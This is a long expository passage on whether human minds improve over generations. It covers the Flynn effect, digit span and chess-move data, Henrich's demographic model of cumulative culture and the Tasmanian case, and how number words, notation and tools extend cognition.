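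American studies are less clear. *Family-level intelligence and maternal health* describes several in which the Flynn effect appeared mainly between families. Genes need not be the cause, since families also differ in money, schooling and much else. The speed of the rise also counts against a genetic explanation. The genetic measure in the ancient DNA study rose by less than one standard deviation in ten thousand years, whereas test scores rose by about two in a century. The units are different, but the difference in pace is very large.

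If the environment raised scores, whether minds grew stronger depends on which changes were responsible. Some would have produced real gains in capacity by making brains healthier. Pietschnig and Voracek cite an estimate that restrictions on lead, which harms children's developing brains, added four or five points in the United States after the 1970s, and they also consider better nutrition and fewer infections. Other changes, such as more schooling or more demanding work, would mainly have given people practice. Scores in rural Kenya rose by about 1.8 points a year between 1984 and 1998, when few people there had televisions or computers, which counts against the popular explanation that these technologies raised scores.

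### Eighty-five years of digit span

If brains had become generally more powerful, we would expect working memory to have grown. Testers have measured digit span, a gauge of working memory, for about as long as intelligence tests have existed, and the psychologist Gilles Gignac found no trend in it. His abstract, published in Thompson's (2014) conference report, describes the forward and backward versions of the test as completely resistant to the Flynn effect over 85 years. The data came from ten studies between 1923 and 2008 that set test norms, according to Wongupparaj (2017). A test that rose at the average rate for fluid reasoning would have gained about 35 IQ points in that time.

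Other researchers have found changes. In a Dutch comparison described by Wongupparaj, digit span rose by half a standard deviation between the late 1960s and the late 1990s. The later group had only 77 people, but if they were a random sample, the margin of error runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.7, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise. Digit span still showed the smallest gain of any part of the test. The largest, 1.48 standard deviations, was on Similarities, in which people say what two things have in common.

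Andrzejewski (2024) summarises Wongupparaj's own work as finding gains in short-term memory, which is enough for repeating a list, and losses in working memory, which people need when they also have to do something with the items. The newest figures, from *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence*, are inconclusive. In this study of about 200 Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers, digit span rose by 0.16 IQ points a year between 1992 and 2016, which is too little to distinguish from no change in so small a group. Verbal fluency rose by 0.32 points a year, while scores on verbal analogies fell by 0.30. Pilots are also a highly selected group, so these trends may partly reflect who applied for the job.

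Jones and Macken (2015), in *Questioning short-term memory and its measurement*, argue that digit span reflects associations learned over the long term, so it is not a pure measure of short-term capacity. If they are right, flat digit span scores are weaker evidence that capacity stayed the same. But then it is a little odd that decades of using telephone numbers, postcodes and PINs did not raise the scores. The safest conclusion is that any rise in digit span was much smaller than the rise in reasoning scores.

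### Whether the same score means the same thing

To compare the minds of two generations, a test needs **measurement invariance**, meaning that people with the same underlying ability get the same score on average, whichever generation they belong to. Guessing can easily break this. On a test of 60 puzzles with eight possible answers each, a cautious person in 1940 might leave the last 16 blank, while an equally able person in 2000 guesses at all of them and gets two more right on average. Pietschnig and Voracek report that, in studies that tested for this directly, guessing accounted for a substantial part of the rise in scores, though large gains remained after researchers allowed for it.

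Psychologists check for invariance by looking at several tests together. In a simple version, a person's score on test *j* is

score = aⱼ + bⱼθ + error,

where θ is general ability, bⱼ is how strongly the test depends on it, and aⱼ is the score of someone whose θ is zero. Invariance requires *a* and *b* to be the same for both generations. If general ability then rises by an amount *d*, the average on each test must rise by bⱼ × d. With *d* = 1, a test with *b* = 0.8 goes up by 0.8 and one with *b* = 0.4 goes up by 0.4. If the gains don't follow this pattern, *a* or *b* has changed on at least some of the tests.

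The Dutch results are hard to explain by a rise in general ability alone. Similarities would have to depend on that ability about three times as strongly as digit span does, yet Gignac found digit span to be a moderately good indicator of it. If digit span did not rise at all, as in his longer record, then *d* must be zero, because *b* for digit span is above zero. The whole rise on other tests must then come from changes in *a* or *b*. But *a* for digit span could have fallen, perhaps because people stopped learning long passages by heart, and this could have hidden a real gain.

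A recent study, *To g or Not to g?*, also found uneven gains among 1,187 American children who took three successive versions of the same test between 1957 and 1999. The gains were not strictly proportional to how well each part of the test reflects general ability. Nonverbal scores rose more than proportional gains would predict, and verbal scores rose less.

Falling scores need the same scrutiny. The review *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* describes research that attributes much of the Norwegian decline to outdated words in the vocabulary test and to people's reliance on calculators. It also cites a recent study of invariance in the Norwegian forces, which suggests that changes in the tests' properties explain the trends better than changes in intelligence do. Comparing brothers can't rule this out, because the younger brother is less likely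 to know a word that has gone out of use and will therefore look less able.

The gains are real even when invariance fails. People in 2000 could solve puzzles that most people in 1930 could not have solved. But the failure means that we can't treat the extra points as extra general ability, and have to ask what these people had learned to do.

### Flynn's explanation

Flynn thought that people had learned to use abstract categories. When asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common, a person today says that both are mammals, which earns full marks on the test. Flynn suggested that many people in 1900 would have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. That answer is true, and more useful to a farmer, but it scores badly. He thought schools, science and office work taught people to classify things, to take hypothetical questions seriously and to look for rules behind unfamiliar symbols.

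This would explain why scores rose so much on Similarities and on matrix puzzles, which require people to treat shapes as examples of a rule. It also fits the digit-span results, since knowing what a mammal is doesn't help anyone remember 4, 9, 1, 7. But Flynn already knew the pattern he was explaining, so the fit is weaker support than a successful prediction would be. Healthier brains could also have contributed to the gains.

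In a 2018 retrospective that Conversable Economist quotes, Flynn compares the rise in IQ scores to a change in basketball. His old youth team came back to play the current one and lost badly. The younger players could shoot and pass with either hand. They had grown up around better basketball, and he doubted they had better genes for the game. He thought small improvements led to further ones. When the average person stayed longer at school, others had to stay longer to keep up, and this raised the average again.

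If the *r* of such a loop is below 1, a small push grows into a larger total and then levels off. Flynn saw signs of diminishing returns from schooling, smaller families and demanding jobs, as such a loop would produce. But Pietschnig and Voracek noted in 2015 that nobody had direct evidence for this feedback, and a slowdown could have other causes. Even if the loop exists, it runs through a whole population, so one pupil who stays at school longer barely changes what everyone else has to do.

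### Chess moves from 1890 to 2014

Chess avoids one problem with intelligence tests because its rules have stayed the same and players' moves are on record. *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) compared the moves in more than 24,000 professional games with the best moves a computer could find. The players included 20 world champions and 4,274 of their opponents, according to the World Economic Forum's *This study of 1.6 million chess moves found the age we hit* (2020).

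The computer program was Stockfish 8, rated above 3,200, compared with 2,872 for the world champion of the time. Nautilus' *Scientists Analyzed 24,000 Chess Matches to Understand Cognition* (2020) explains that the analysis left out standard moves at the beginning and end of games, because players often know them by heart. The researchers also followed the same players over many years, so they could estimate the effect of age by comparing each player, talented or ordinary, with themselves at different ages.

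Performance rose steeply until the early twenties, then levelled off, peaked at about 35 and declined after that. The real decline may be steeper, as Uwe Sunde points out in *Better than our predecessors* (2020), an announcement from his university, LMU Munich. Professionals tend to leave tournaments when they are no longer competitive, so those still playing after 50 are unusually good for their age.

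Later generations also played better at the same age. Players born after the 1970s performed about 8% better than those born around the 1870s. If the earlier players had found the computer's move 50 times in 100, an 8% improvement would mean 54 times. The researchers measured the quality of chess moves, though the World Economic Forum's article describes the result as a rise in cognitive ability. The researchers suggest that greater experience can explain the change, perhaps because of better education and training.

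The improvement followed birth cohorts more closely than calendar years, and the gain belonged mostly to people who grew up later. If a new book or tournament rule had improved everyone's play at once, players of 20 and 50 would have gained together. Researchers can't completely separate the effects of age, period and cohort, because anyone who is 30 in 2010 was born in about 1980. *Chess databases as a research vehicle in psychology* warns that the three are easily confused in chess records for this reason, and that few players compete throughout their lives.

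Chess performance rose faster in the 1990s, when strong chess programs became available on home computers. The improvement was especially clear in players under 20, according to Cosmos' *Technology helps make better chess players*. A teenager could now play a strong opponent and find out which moves were mistakes without living near a strong club. *Computers and chess masters* describes a comparison from the 1980s, in which West German players, who could buy chess computers, improved more than Soviet players, who lacked them. But the two countries differed in many other ways. Soviet players already had excellent training, so they may have had less room to improve. Software also can't explain progress before 1977, when the first commercial chess computers appeared.

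Players who train with a computer may also come to prefer the kinds of moves computers choose, which would raise their scores in a study like this one. But Stockfish is so much stronger than any human that playing more like it usually means playing better.

Japanese chess, or shogi, provides some evidence about who gains from such training. Yamamura and Hayashi (2024), in *AI, ageing and brain-work productivity*, studied professional games from 1968 to 2019 and found that the spread of artificial intelligence reduced the effect of innate ability on results. The gap between players of the same age narrowed, while the gap between younger and older players grew. Winning rates can't show whether everyone improved, because one player's win is another's loss. Still, one would expect the gap between players of the same age to narrow if good training had become available to players who previously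 had to rely more on talent.

### Whose improvement it was

A modern grandmaster can't use a computer during a tournament game, and someone taking an intelligence test has no teacher beside them. The improvement remains without that help, so by this rough test it now belongs to the person. They also had to learn the skills through their own effort.

The same player born in 1870 would have had fewer strong opponents and no program to point out mistakes, and would probably have played worse chess with an equally good brain. The Norwegian brothers also scored differently depending on when they grew up, even though they had the same parents. These gains are individual in the sense that each person has the ability, but most of the gain is collective if we count it by where the training and concepts came from.

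The answer therefore depends partly on what we count as part of a mind. The distinction still matters in practice to someone who wants to improve without help, because the players in the chess study improved by learning from earlier players' games rather than by working on their own minds in isolation. The next generation could then learn from their games.

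## How knowledge accumulates across people and generations

A chess player born in 1990 could begin with openings that earlier players had spent a century working out. Anthropologists call this kind of knowledge **cumulative culture**. People learn it from one another and build on it until it exceeds what one person could invent alone. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared the process to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns only forwards. Someone improves a tool, others copy the improvement accurately enough to preserve it, and the next inventor starts from there.

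Tomasello thought accumulation was what set human culture apart. In *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022), Borg, Buskell and colleagues accept newer evidence that other animals accumulate improvements too, but suggest that only human culture is open-ended, with no limit fixed in advance. Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro, for example, flew homing pigeons in pairs and repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a new one. Over several such generations, the routes became more direct, but they could only improve until they were straight lines home.

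If a ratchet explains most of human progress, the growth of knowledge is poor evidence that any one mind can improve itself.

### What a capable person can't work out alone

In 1860 Robert Burke led an expedition out of Melbourne to cross Australia from south to north. He and three companions almost reached the north coast, but one died on the way back. When the others returned to their depot at Cooper Creek in April 1861, the party that should have waited for them had left that morning. Burke, William Wills and John King soon ran short of food. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern whose spore cases they ground into flour, and the explorers began to gather and prepare nardoo themselves. They ate a lot of it but still grew weaker. Burke and Wills died within about ten weeks. King went to live with the Yandruwandha and was still alive when a rescue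 party arrived in September.

Part of the explanation is probably that nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha prepared it in a way that seems to have removed much of the danger, but the explorers apparently copied only part of their method. According to *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, Henrich and the anthropologist Richard McElreath use the expedition to show that neither advanced equipment nor long exposure to a place can replace local knowledge. In 2011 Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Henrich argued more generally that people live in deserts and on Arctic coasts because they inherit ways of finding food, making clothes and building shelters there, and that no individual is clever enough to work all of these out in time to survive. They call this the cultural niche hypothesis.

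The expedition is an imperfect test of this argument because the men were exhausted and had only a few weeks to learn, and Burke drove some of the Yandruwandha away when they offered help. The men's deaths show that a good brain can't quickly make up for missing knowledge, but not how the Yandruwandha acquired that knowledge, and somebody must have discovered each step.

Bitter manioc, or cassava, is a harder case for individual reasoning. The root contains cyanide, which people remove by long soaking and toasting. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* explains that amounts too small to taste can cause serious harm over the years. A sensible cook who skipped a tedious step would therefore notice nothing wrong, and would be safer following tradition than her own judgement. The paper also argues that modest intelligence, applied by many people over many generations,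 can produce things far more sophisticated than any single genius could invent.

Young children seem well prepared to learn in this way. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children of about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On tasks about space, quantity and cause, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right. On social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone or following a pointing finger, the children got about 74% right and the apes about a third. The comparison somewhat favours the children, because the experimenters were human. Human adults are far better than apes at physical reasoning, so if children at this age are level with chimpanzees on physical problems and ahead in learning from others, some of the adult advantage probably comes from what they go on to learn.

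### A wheel that improved along a chain of people

In 2019, Maxime Derex and his colleagues tested whether a device can improve when its makers don't understand it. They built a wheel with a weight that could slide along each of its four spokes, and asked people to make it roll down a sloping track as fast as possible. People worked in chains of five. Each person had five tries and could see the settings and speeds of the previous person's last two.

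Two physical effects influence the wheel's speed. Weights near the axle make the wheel easier to set spinning, and a weight that starts high up gives the wheel an initial push as the weight falls. After their tries, the participants looked at pairs of wheels and predicted which would be faster. The wheels got faster along the chains, but the participants' predictions didn't improve. In another version, people could also write down a theory for the next person. Their theories usually covered only one of the two effects, and people who received such a theory explored the other effect less. The wheels did about as well as before, and overall understanding still didn't improve.

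People can improve the wheel without understanding it because they can test each change on the track. A person moves a weight for a bad reason, or for none, sees that the wheel is faster and passes on the setting. This works best when the result is quick and easy to measure, as it was here. The harm from manioc takes years to appear, so people would need another way to find out which methods are safe.

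François Osiurak and his colleagues published a partial replication in 2021. The wheel got faster in both experiments, but in theirs, unlike in Derex's, people's understanding of the physics increased too. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from Derex's result that understanding contributes nothing. Hadza hunters in Tanzania seem to fall between these two results. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood asked them about the mechanics of their bows and found that they understood some of the principles but not others.

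### How many people it takes to keep a skill

Even careful learners usually end up a little worse than their teacher, so we might expect skills to decay. In the mathematical model Henrich (2004) built in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, whether they do depends on how many people are learning.

Suppose N people in each generation learn to make fishing nets, and *z* measures each person's skill. Henrich (2006) clarified in reply to a critic that *z* covers knowledge as well as dexterity. Everyone in the new generation tries to copy the best net-maker of the previous one, whose skill is *z*ₕ. Most fall short, but a few surpass that net-maker through luck or experiment.

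Henrich describes the results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. Its peak, the most common result, is a distance α below the skill of the person copied. The spread of the results is β. The average of a Gumbel distribution is slightly above its peak, by βε, where ε is a mathematical constant of about 0.577. The new generation's average is therefore

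zₕ − α + βε.

The next step is to find how far the best of N people is above the average. In a Gumbel distribution with its peak at *m*, the chance that one person's skill is below some level *x* is

exp(−e^(−(x − m)/β)).

The chance that all N people are below *x* is that expression raised to the power N, which works out as

exp(−e^(−(x − m − β ln N)/β)).

This is the original curve moved up by β ln N. On average, then, the best of N people is β ln N above the group's average. The new generation starts with that advantage, loses α and gets back βε, so average skill changes by

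−α + β(ε + ln N)

in each generation. The result is positive only if N is larger than e^(α/β − ε). A skill with a high α/β is one that people find hard to copy and tend to get wrong in similar ways.

| α/β | Learners needed to keep the skill |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

If α = 7 and β = 1, average skill falls by 1.8 per generation with 100 learners, stays the same with 616, and rises by about 0.5 with 1,000. The individuals are equally capable in all three cases, and the typical learner is always worse than the person they copied. The larger group improves because it is more likely to include someone unusually good, whom the next generation can copy.

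A large β, which means that people's attempts differ widely, helps because one person's mistake may turn out to be an improvement that others can copy. If everyone makes the same mistake, no attempt is more worth copying than any other.

In the compounding formula, a population of constant size above the threshold has an *r* of exactly 1, because every generation adds the same amount of skill. If better nets feed more people, N grows and so does the gain, which pushes *r* above 1. But the effect is weak, because doubling N adds only 0.69β to the gain, whether the population goes from 500 to 1,000 or from 5 million to 10 million. The model also keeps α constant as skill advances. If better nets are harder to learn to make, α will rise until progress stops.

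Small groups can also lose a skill by accident. *Model 9*, an online lesson based on Henrich's model, gives the example of making fishhooks, which is hard to do. If each expert has a one-in-five chance of dying or forgetting the skill before teaching anyone, the chance that the group loses it is 4% with two experts and about 0.03% with five.

### Tasmania

Henrich devised the model to explain the history of Tasmania. People walked there about 34,000 years ago, when it was still joined to Australia. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas created a strait, now about 200 km wide, that cut the Tasmanians off from the mainland. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, barbed spears and several kinds of net.

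Some of the difference was due to losses. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers about 7,000 years old, and fifteen for every bone tool in layers about 4,000 years old. Bone tools then vanished. Fish bones, once common, disappear from sites all over the island by about 3,800 years ago, and early visitors reported that the idea of eating fish disgusted the Tasmanians. Stone tools, meanwhile, became slightly finer. The model predicts this mixture, because a fall in N should affect hard skills first and may leave easier ones still improving.

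Henrich starts with an estimated population of 4,000, excludes children, and assumes that men and women learned different skills, which gives 800 to 1,000 learners. Groups of that size could keep skills with an α/β up to about 7.3 or 7.5, while a network of 4,000 learners could keep skills up to about 8.9. A fall from 4,000 to 1,000 learners would therefore put skills between those limits at risk. But nobody has measured α or β for a Tasmanian craft, so the calculation shows that such a loss is possible but can't show that one happened for this reason.

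The other obvious explanation is that the Tasmanians gave up tools they no longer needed. Henrich argues against this by comparing them with the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, who hunted similar animals in a similar but harsher climate. The Ona and Yahgan had sewn clothes, nets, bows and barbed spears, and their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools to make. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north. The comparison is good evidence that a cold coast doesn't make such equipment useless, but it can't separate the effects of population, contact and other differences between the two places.

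Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute the facts. They say that bone points are the only kind of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that they are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on to weave baskets, build shelters, mine ochre and make shell necklaces, all of which are harder. Vaesen and colleagues also list seaworthy bark canoes among the harder crafts, whereas Henrich describes crude rafts that women sometimes had to pull along while swimming.

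The fish bones may not be evidence of fishing either. Henrich mentions a suggestion that they came from the stomachs of seals, though he points out that seal bones continue in later layers after fish bones stop. If the Tasmanians never fished and the mainlanders developed many of their tools after the separation, the case is mostly about gains on the mainland and much less about losses in Tasmania.

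Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, found that Henrich's result largely holds if skills follow an ordinary bell curve, though falls in population then do less damage. But he argues that the model explains losses of skill better than gains, because Henrich assumes that everyone finds and copies the most skilled person. If skills decay even then, they will surely decay when people choose their teachers badly. The same assumption makes gains too easy, so the model may overestimate how much a growing population adds.

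### Whether people copy the best

Vaesen and colleagues also object that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents. In simulations where children copy only their parents, or where everyone copies the most common method, a larger population has no advantage. They add that people can respond to a decline in skill by practising more, so a group that loses its best net-makers won't necessarily stop making nets.

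Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that learning from parents is usually only the first stage. People later learn from others who are visibly more successful, as young Aka hunters in central Africa do from great hunters. Henrich's original paper already included the case where a proportion *p* of learners copy the best person and the rest copy their parents. In his formula, this slows progress by the factor *p* but leaves the threshold unchanged.

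That formula is rather generous because it counts no loss from people who learn from their parents. A rough calculation suggests that the main result holds without this assumption. If half the learners copy the best net-maker, that half must number about 616 for its best member to match the old standard, so the whole group needs about 1,230 people instead of 616. If one learner in ten copies the best, the group needs about 6,160. The number of people matters as long as some learners look beyond their own family, but the threshold depends heavily on how many do.

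Part of the disagreement is about what counts as complex. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* points out that some models measure complexity by how inaccurately people copy a thing, some by the number of its parts, and some by its usefulness. A ritual song may have no parts in the sense that a harpoon does, yet be much harder to learn than a bone point.

### Evidence from laboratories and islands

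In an experiment published in 2013, Derex and his colleagues showed people how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net in a computer game. The participants then played in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and could see one another's results. Larger groups lost less of what they had been shown, improved on it more often, and were more likely to keep making both items.

In 2014, Michael Muthukrishna and his colleagues tested how skills pass through chains of ten generations. Newcomers learned from either one or five members of the previous generation how to reproduce a picture with image-editing software. Skill increased in the chains with five teachers, and by the last generation their weakest member did better than the strongest member of the chains with one teacher. A second experiment began with an expert in tying climbing knots. Skill fell in both kinds of chain, but less in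 those with five teachers.

These results show that the mechanism can work when people have several others to copy, but it doesn't always. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* describes an experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four predecessors. People who saw more planes had better ones available to copy, but among these chains, flight distances improved only in those with one predecessor. People who worked on their own planes without seeing anyone else's improved about as much as the one-predecessor chains. The researchers suspect that seeing several designs overloaded people's working memory, so they couldn't pick out what made the best one good. If so, the kind of individual limit that training has hardly changed also restricts how much a group can teach its members.

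In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd looked outside the laboratory for the effect of population size on technology. They counted the kinds of fishing tool in ten island societies of Oceania at about the time of European contact. Overall, larger populations had more kinds. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. There were exceptions, since Tikopia had 22 kinds for 1,500 people while the Trobriand Islands had 19 for 8,000. Societies in frequent contact with others also tended to have more than their size alone would predict.

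Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, such as the risk of food shortage. Two supported an effect of population. One was Kline and Boyd's, and the other was *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, which covered 45 groups from several continents. The other six found no effect after accounting for other factors, and in four of them only environmental risk was related to tool complexity. Even the two positive studies have a weakness, because larger societies also have more specialists. A full-time blacksmith has more hours to master a difficult craft, which would produce the same correlation even if the number of learners had no effect.

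Henrich and colleagues answer that the negative studies counted the wrong people. A band of 200 hunters who regularly meet their neighbours may draw on the knowledge of thousands, so a census of the band is a poor measure of the population sharing knowledge. The point is fair, although it applies less to islands, where the sea limits contact. It also makes the theory harder to test. Unless researchers measure contact separately, supporters can explain away any small group with many tools by saying it must have had plenty of contact with other groups.

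In a simulation of Central African hunter-gatherers, reported in *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers*, populations shrank and progress stalled when the climate worsened. Groups could still keep what they knew if they picked up ideas from distant camps at least as fast as they lost their own. As long-distance borrowing became more common, the correlation between population and complexity rose from 0.27 to 0.47.

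### The collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich name three things that determine how fast a population, or collective brain, innovates: how many people are in contact with each other, how accurately they learn, and how much their ideas and methods vary. These correspond roughly to N, α and β in Henrich's model, where more accurate learning means a lower α.

Each member of a group needs to know only a small part of what the whole group knows. *The origins of human cumulative culture* calls knowledge spread over many people "network memory" and traces it to the way hunter-gatherers live in small bands that visit and marry into one another. One family knows the medicinal plants and another knows the best way to make a bow. Sharing knowledge this way avoids the limits of individual memory, but it makes people depend on each other, since anyone who leaves takes only a small part of the group's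 knowledge with them.

Groups sometimes solve problems better when their members have less contact. In 2016 Derex and Boyd asked groups of six to develop a virtual medicine by combining ingredients. There were two promising lines of development, and the best medicines combined the products of both. In fully connected groups, everyone saw the first success and copied it, so the group usually followed only one line. When the experimenters divided the groups into smaller units with only occasional contact, different units followed different lines, and their members could later combine the results. These partly separated groups produced better medicines. However, the experimenters had designed the task to reward variety, and full contact would presumably be quicker on a problem with one obvious path.

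Contact raises N but can lower β, because people who all copy the same success stop trying different things. Henrich treats N and β as independent, so his formula leaves out this drop in β.

Cities provide a rough modern comparison. *The benefits and costs of agglomeration* (Gomez-Lievano and Fragkias, 2024) reports that an American metropolitan area twice as large as another has average wages about 4% higher. People in large cities may be more productive because they learn from more neighbours. But productive people may also prefer to move to large cities, and a good port can make a city both large and rich, so the 4% doesn't measure how much a worker gains from contact with others.

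### How much depends on individual reasoning

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks this approach understates the role of thought. In his view, humans succeed mainly because they can reason about cause and effect. A plant needs many generations to evolve a poison, and an antelope to evolve speed, but a person can invent a way to remove the poison or trap the antelope within a lifetime. Language then lets people share the invention with little effort. Pinker agrees that knowledge accumulates, but denies that it does so chiefly through lucky mistakes in copying.

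Gabora and Smith (2018), in *Two Cognitive Transitions Underlying the Capacity for Cultural Evolution*, similarly complain that many models attribute new ideas to copying errors or to individual learning (picking up information from the environment). Neither is creative thought, which produces something that wasn't there to be observed. Their example is the arrowhead. A person who remembers being pricked by a thorn might connect it with hunting, because both involve something sharp going into flesh, and think of making a pointed weapon.

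Osiurak and Reynaud argued in 2020 that even copying requires what they call technical reasoning, which means thinking about what physical objects can do to one another. A learner who watches someone make an axe can't see how hard the stone is or why the binding holds. The learner has to work these things out, so copying a technique partly means reinventing it.

Henrich's model is compatible with much of this. He says improvements come from occasional experiments as well as lucky errors, and β includes both. He claims that reasoning doesn't raise the average learner's skill above the teacher's, because earlier generations have already made the improvements that are easy to think of. A few people may still reason their way to something better, and the rest can copy them.

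The model can also be used to compare the effects of better reasoning and a larger population. If better technical reasoning lets learners reconstruct more of what they see, lowering α from 7 to 6 while β stays at 1, the number of learners needed falls from 616 to 227. A modest improvement in every individual's ability to learn would therefore benefit that skill as much as having 2.7 times as many people. Population size and individual ability are partial substitutes, so evidence that one matters isn't evidence against the other.

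Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025), in *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*, tested how individuals' existing knowledge affects invention. Their 1,243 participants started with six items and tried to make new ones by combining up to three at a time. There were 178 more items to discover, and each discovery could be used in later combinations. Half the participants saw pictures of familiar things, such as a stone or a branch, and the other half saw abstract symbols, but the rules for combining items were the same. Some people worked alone, and others worked in groups of six and could look at each other's discoveries.

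Groups that saw the items as familiar pictures discovered about 70% more of them than groups that saw symbols. With symbols, people working alone did no better than a computer program that combined items at random. In groups, the random programs gained more from copying each other than people did. General intelligence and the chance to learn from others were of little use when nobody knew what the items were. Ten items allow 285 combinations, so it helps a great deal to know which ones to ignore. People who recognised the items tried fewer, more sensible combinations, such as a cutting stone with a handle.

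The experiment supports Pinker in one respect, since people given familiar items didn't invent at random. But some of the knowledge that guided them, such as what a sharp stone is good for, came from other people. The abstract symbols also removed physical properties as well as vocabulary. A person can feel the weight of an unfamiliar rock and see whether it chips, but can't examine a symbol this way, so the result can't show that reasoning would fail with real but unfamiliar objects. Yaman and colleagues acknowledge that their task involved no physical objects, had a fixed set of answers and was easier to make sense of than many real inventions.

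They also ran a simulation in which people could learn from others, build up knowledge of which items go together, or do both. Populations that did both discovered about twice as many items as those that only learned from others. Every copied discovery also taught the learner something about which combinations were likely to work, so learning from others made individuals better at inventing. This gain in the ability to improve further takes place in individual minds, although most of the material for it comes from other people. The simulated children received their parents' knowledge of the items directly at birth, whereas real children spend years acquiring it from people who may pass on only part of what they know.

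## Tools and institutions that speed up further progress

Number words are among the first things a child learns from other people, and they change what the child's brain can do without equipment. The Pirahã, hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon, seem to have no number words, so researchers have studied how Pirahã adults deal with quantities.

### Counting, place value and an abacus in the head

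In *Number as a cognitive technology* (2008), Frank, Everett and colleagues showed Pirahã speakers spools of thread and asked how many there were. When the number rose from one to ten, everyone used the word *hói* for a single spool, but when it fell from ten to one, some people used *hói* for as many as six. The word therefore seems to mean something like "few", and the language appears to have no word for exactly one.

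The researchers also asked 14 adults to lay out a line of balloons that matched the number of spools. Nine of them did the last task.

| Where the spools were | Correct trials |
|---|---|
| In an even row, parallel to the balloons | 54 of 56 |
| In the same row, but in irregular groups | 50 of 56 |
| In a row pointing away from the person | 24 of 56 |
| In a row, then hidden behind a folder | 24 of 56 |
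| Dropped one by one into a cup | 12 of 36 |

In the first two tasks, a person can put one balloon next to each spool without knowing the total. In the others, they have to keep track of the exact number while looking elsewhere, and mistakes grew with the number. With ten spools, a typical answer was off by one or two. Frank and colleagues concluded that the Pirahã understand exact quantity but can't remember it reliably without number words. Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson (2008) found in *Language as a Cognitive Technology* that English speakers match the same way when they can't count, so the difference probably isn't in the brain.

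Others think number words do more than help memory. In 2004 Peter Gordon found that the Pirahã made mistakes even with parallel rows, perhaps because the batteries he used rolled about. But Caleb Everett and Keren Madora found such mistakes again in 2012, with more than three objects. *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, which compares three studies, concludes that language is fundamental to recognising exact quantities above three. Cognition and Culture's *The debate over maths in the Amazon* mentions that Stanislas Dehaene and Elizabeth Spelke, two well-known researchers on number, also doubted the 2008 result. On either view, number words let an ordinary brain do something it otherwise does badly.

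Written numbers can help much more, but it depends on the notation. To multiply XXXVI by XXVII symbol by symbol, a person would have to find 25 small products, such as X × V = L, and then sort and combine them. The Romans generally calculated with counters or an abacus instead. In **place-value notation**, the position of a digit shows whether it stands for ones, tens or hundreds, so the same problem needs only four products:

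36 × 27 = (3 × 2) hundreds + (3 × 7 + 6 × 2) tens + (6 × 7) ones = 600 + 330 + 42 = 972.

A child who knows the times table up to 9 × 9 can use this method on numbers of any size. The notation also made other tools easier to build. Logarithms, which John Napier published in 1614, turn multiplication into addition. In the base-ten version that soon followed, the logarithms of 36 and 27 are 1.5563 and 1.4314. Their sum, 2.9877, is the logarithm of 972, the product of 36 and 27. The calculation takes a minute or so, but only because somebody else spent years calculating the table.

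People can learn to use some tools in their heads. Children in India and Japan who train on an abacus learn to picture its beads and can then calculate quickly without it. Michael Frank and David Barner reported in 2012 that Indian children remembered the picture as a set of columns and could hold about three or four at a time. Talking disturbed their arithmetic relatively little, so they seem to have had a way of representing exact numbers without words.

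Barner, Frank and their colleagues then ran a three-year randomised trial with 204 schoolchildren, published in 2016. The children who learned the mental abacus became better at arithmetic than the control group, but their working memory didn't improve. Those who began with better spatial memory learned the technique best, so the skill, like SF's running times, still depended on a limited capacity.

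### Whether a tool can be part of a mind

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a tool outside the head can be part of a mind. They imagined two people who want to visit a museum in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it.

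Clark and Chalmers reason that if we would call a process part of thinking when it happens in the head, we should also call it part of thinking when it happens elsewhere. This doesn't make every book in a library part of the reader's mind, because they also set conditions, which Otto's notebook meets. Otto always has it with him, can find things in it easily and trusts what he finds without checking. He also put the information there because he had already accepted it, though Clark and Chalmers are less sure this last condition is necessary.

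The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a thing can affect a mind constantly without being part of it, and that notebooks don't behave much like human memory. For example, people remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, but the middle of Otto's list is as legible as the rest. Supporters can reply that a notebook can still be a form of memory without sharing the quirks of human memory.

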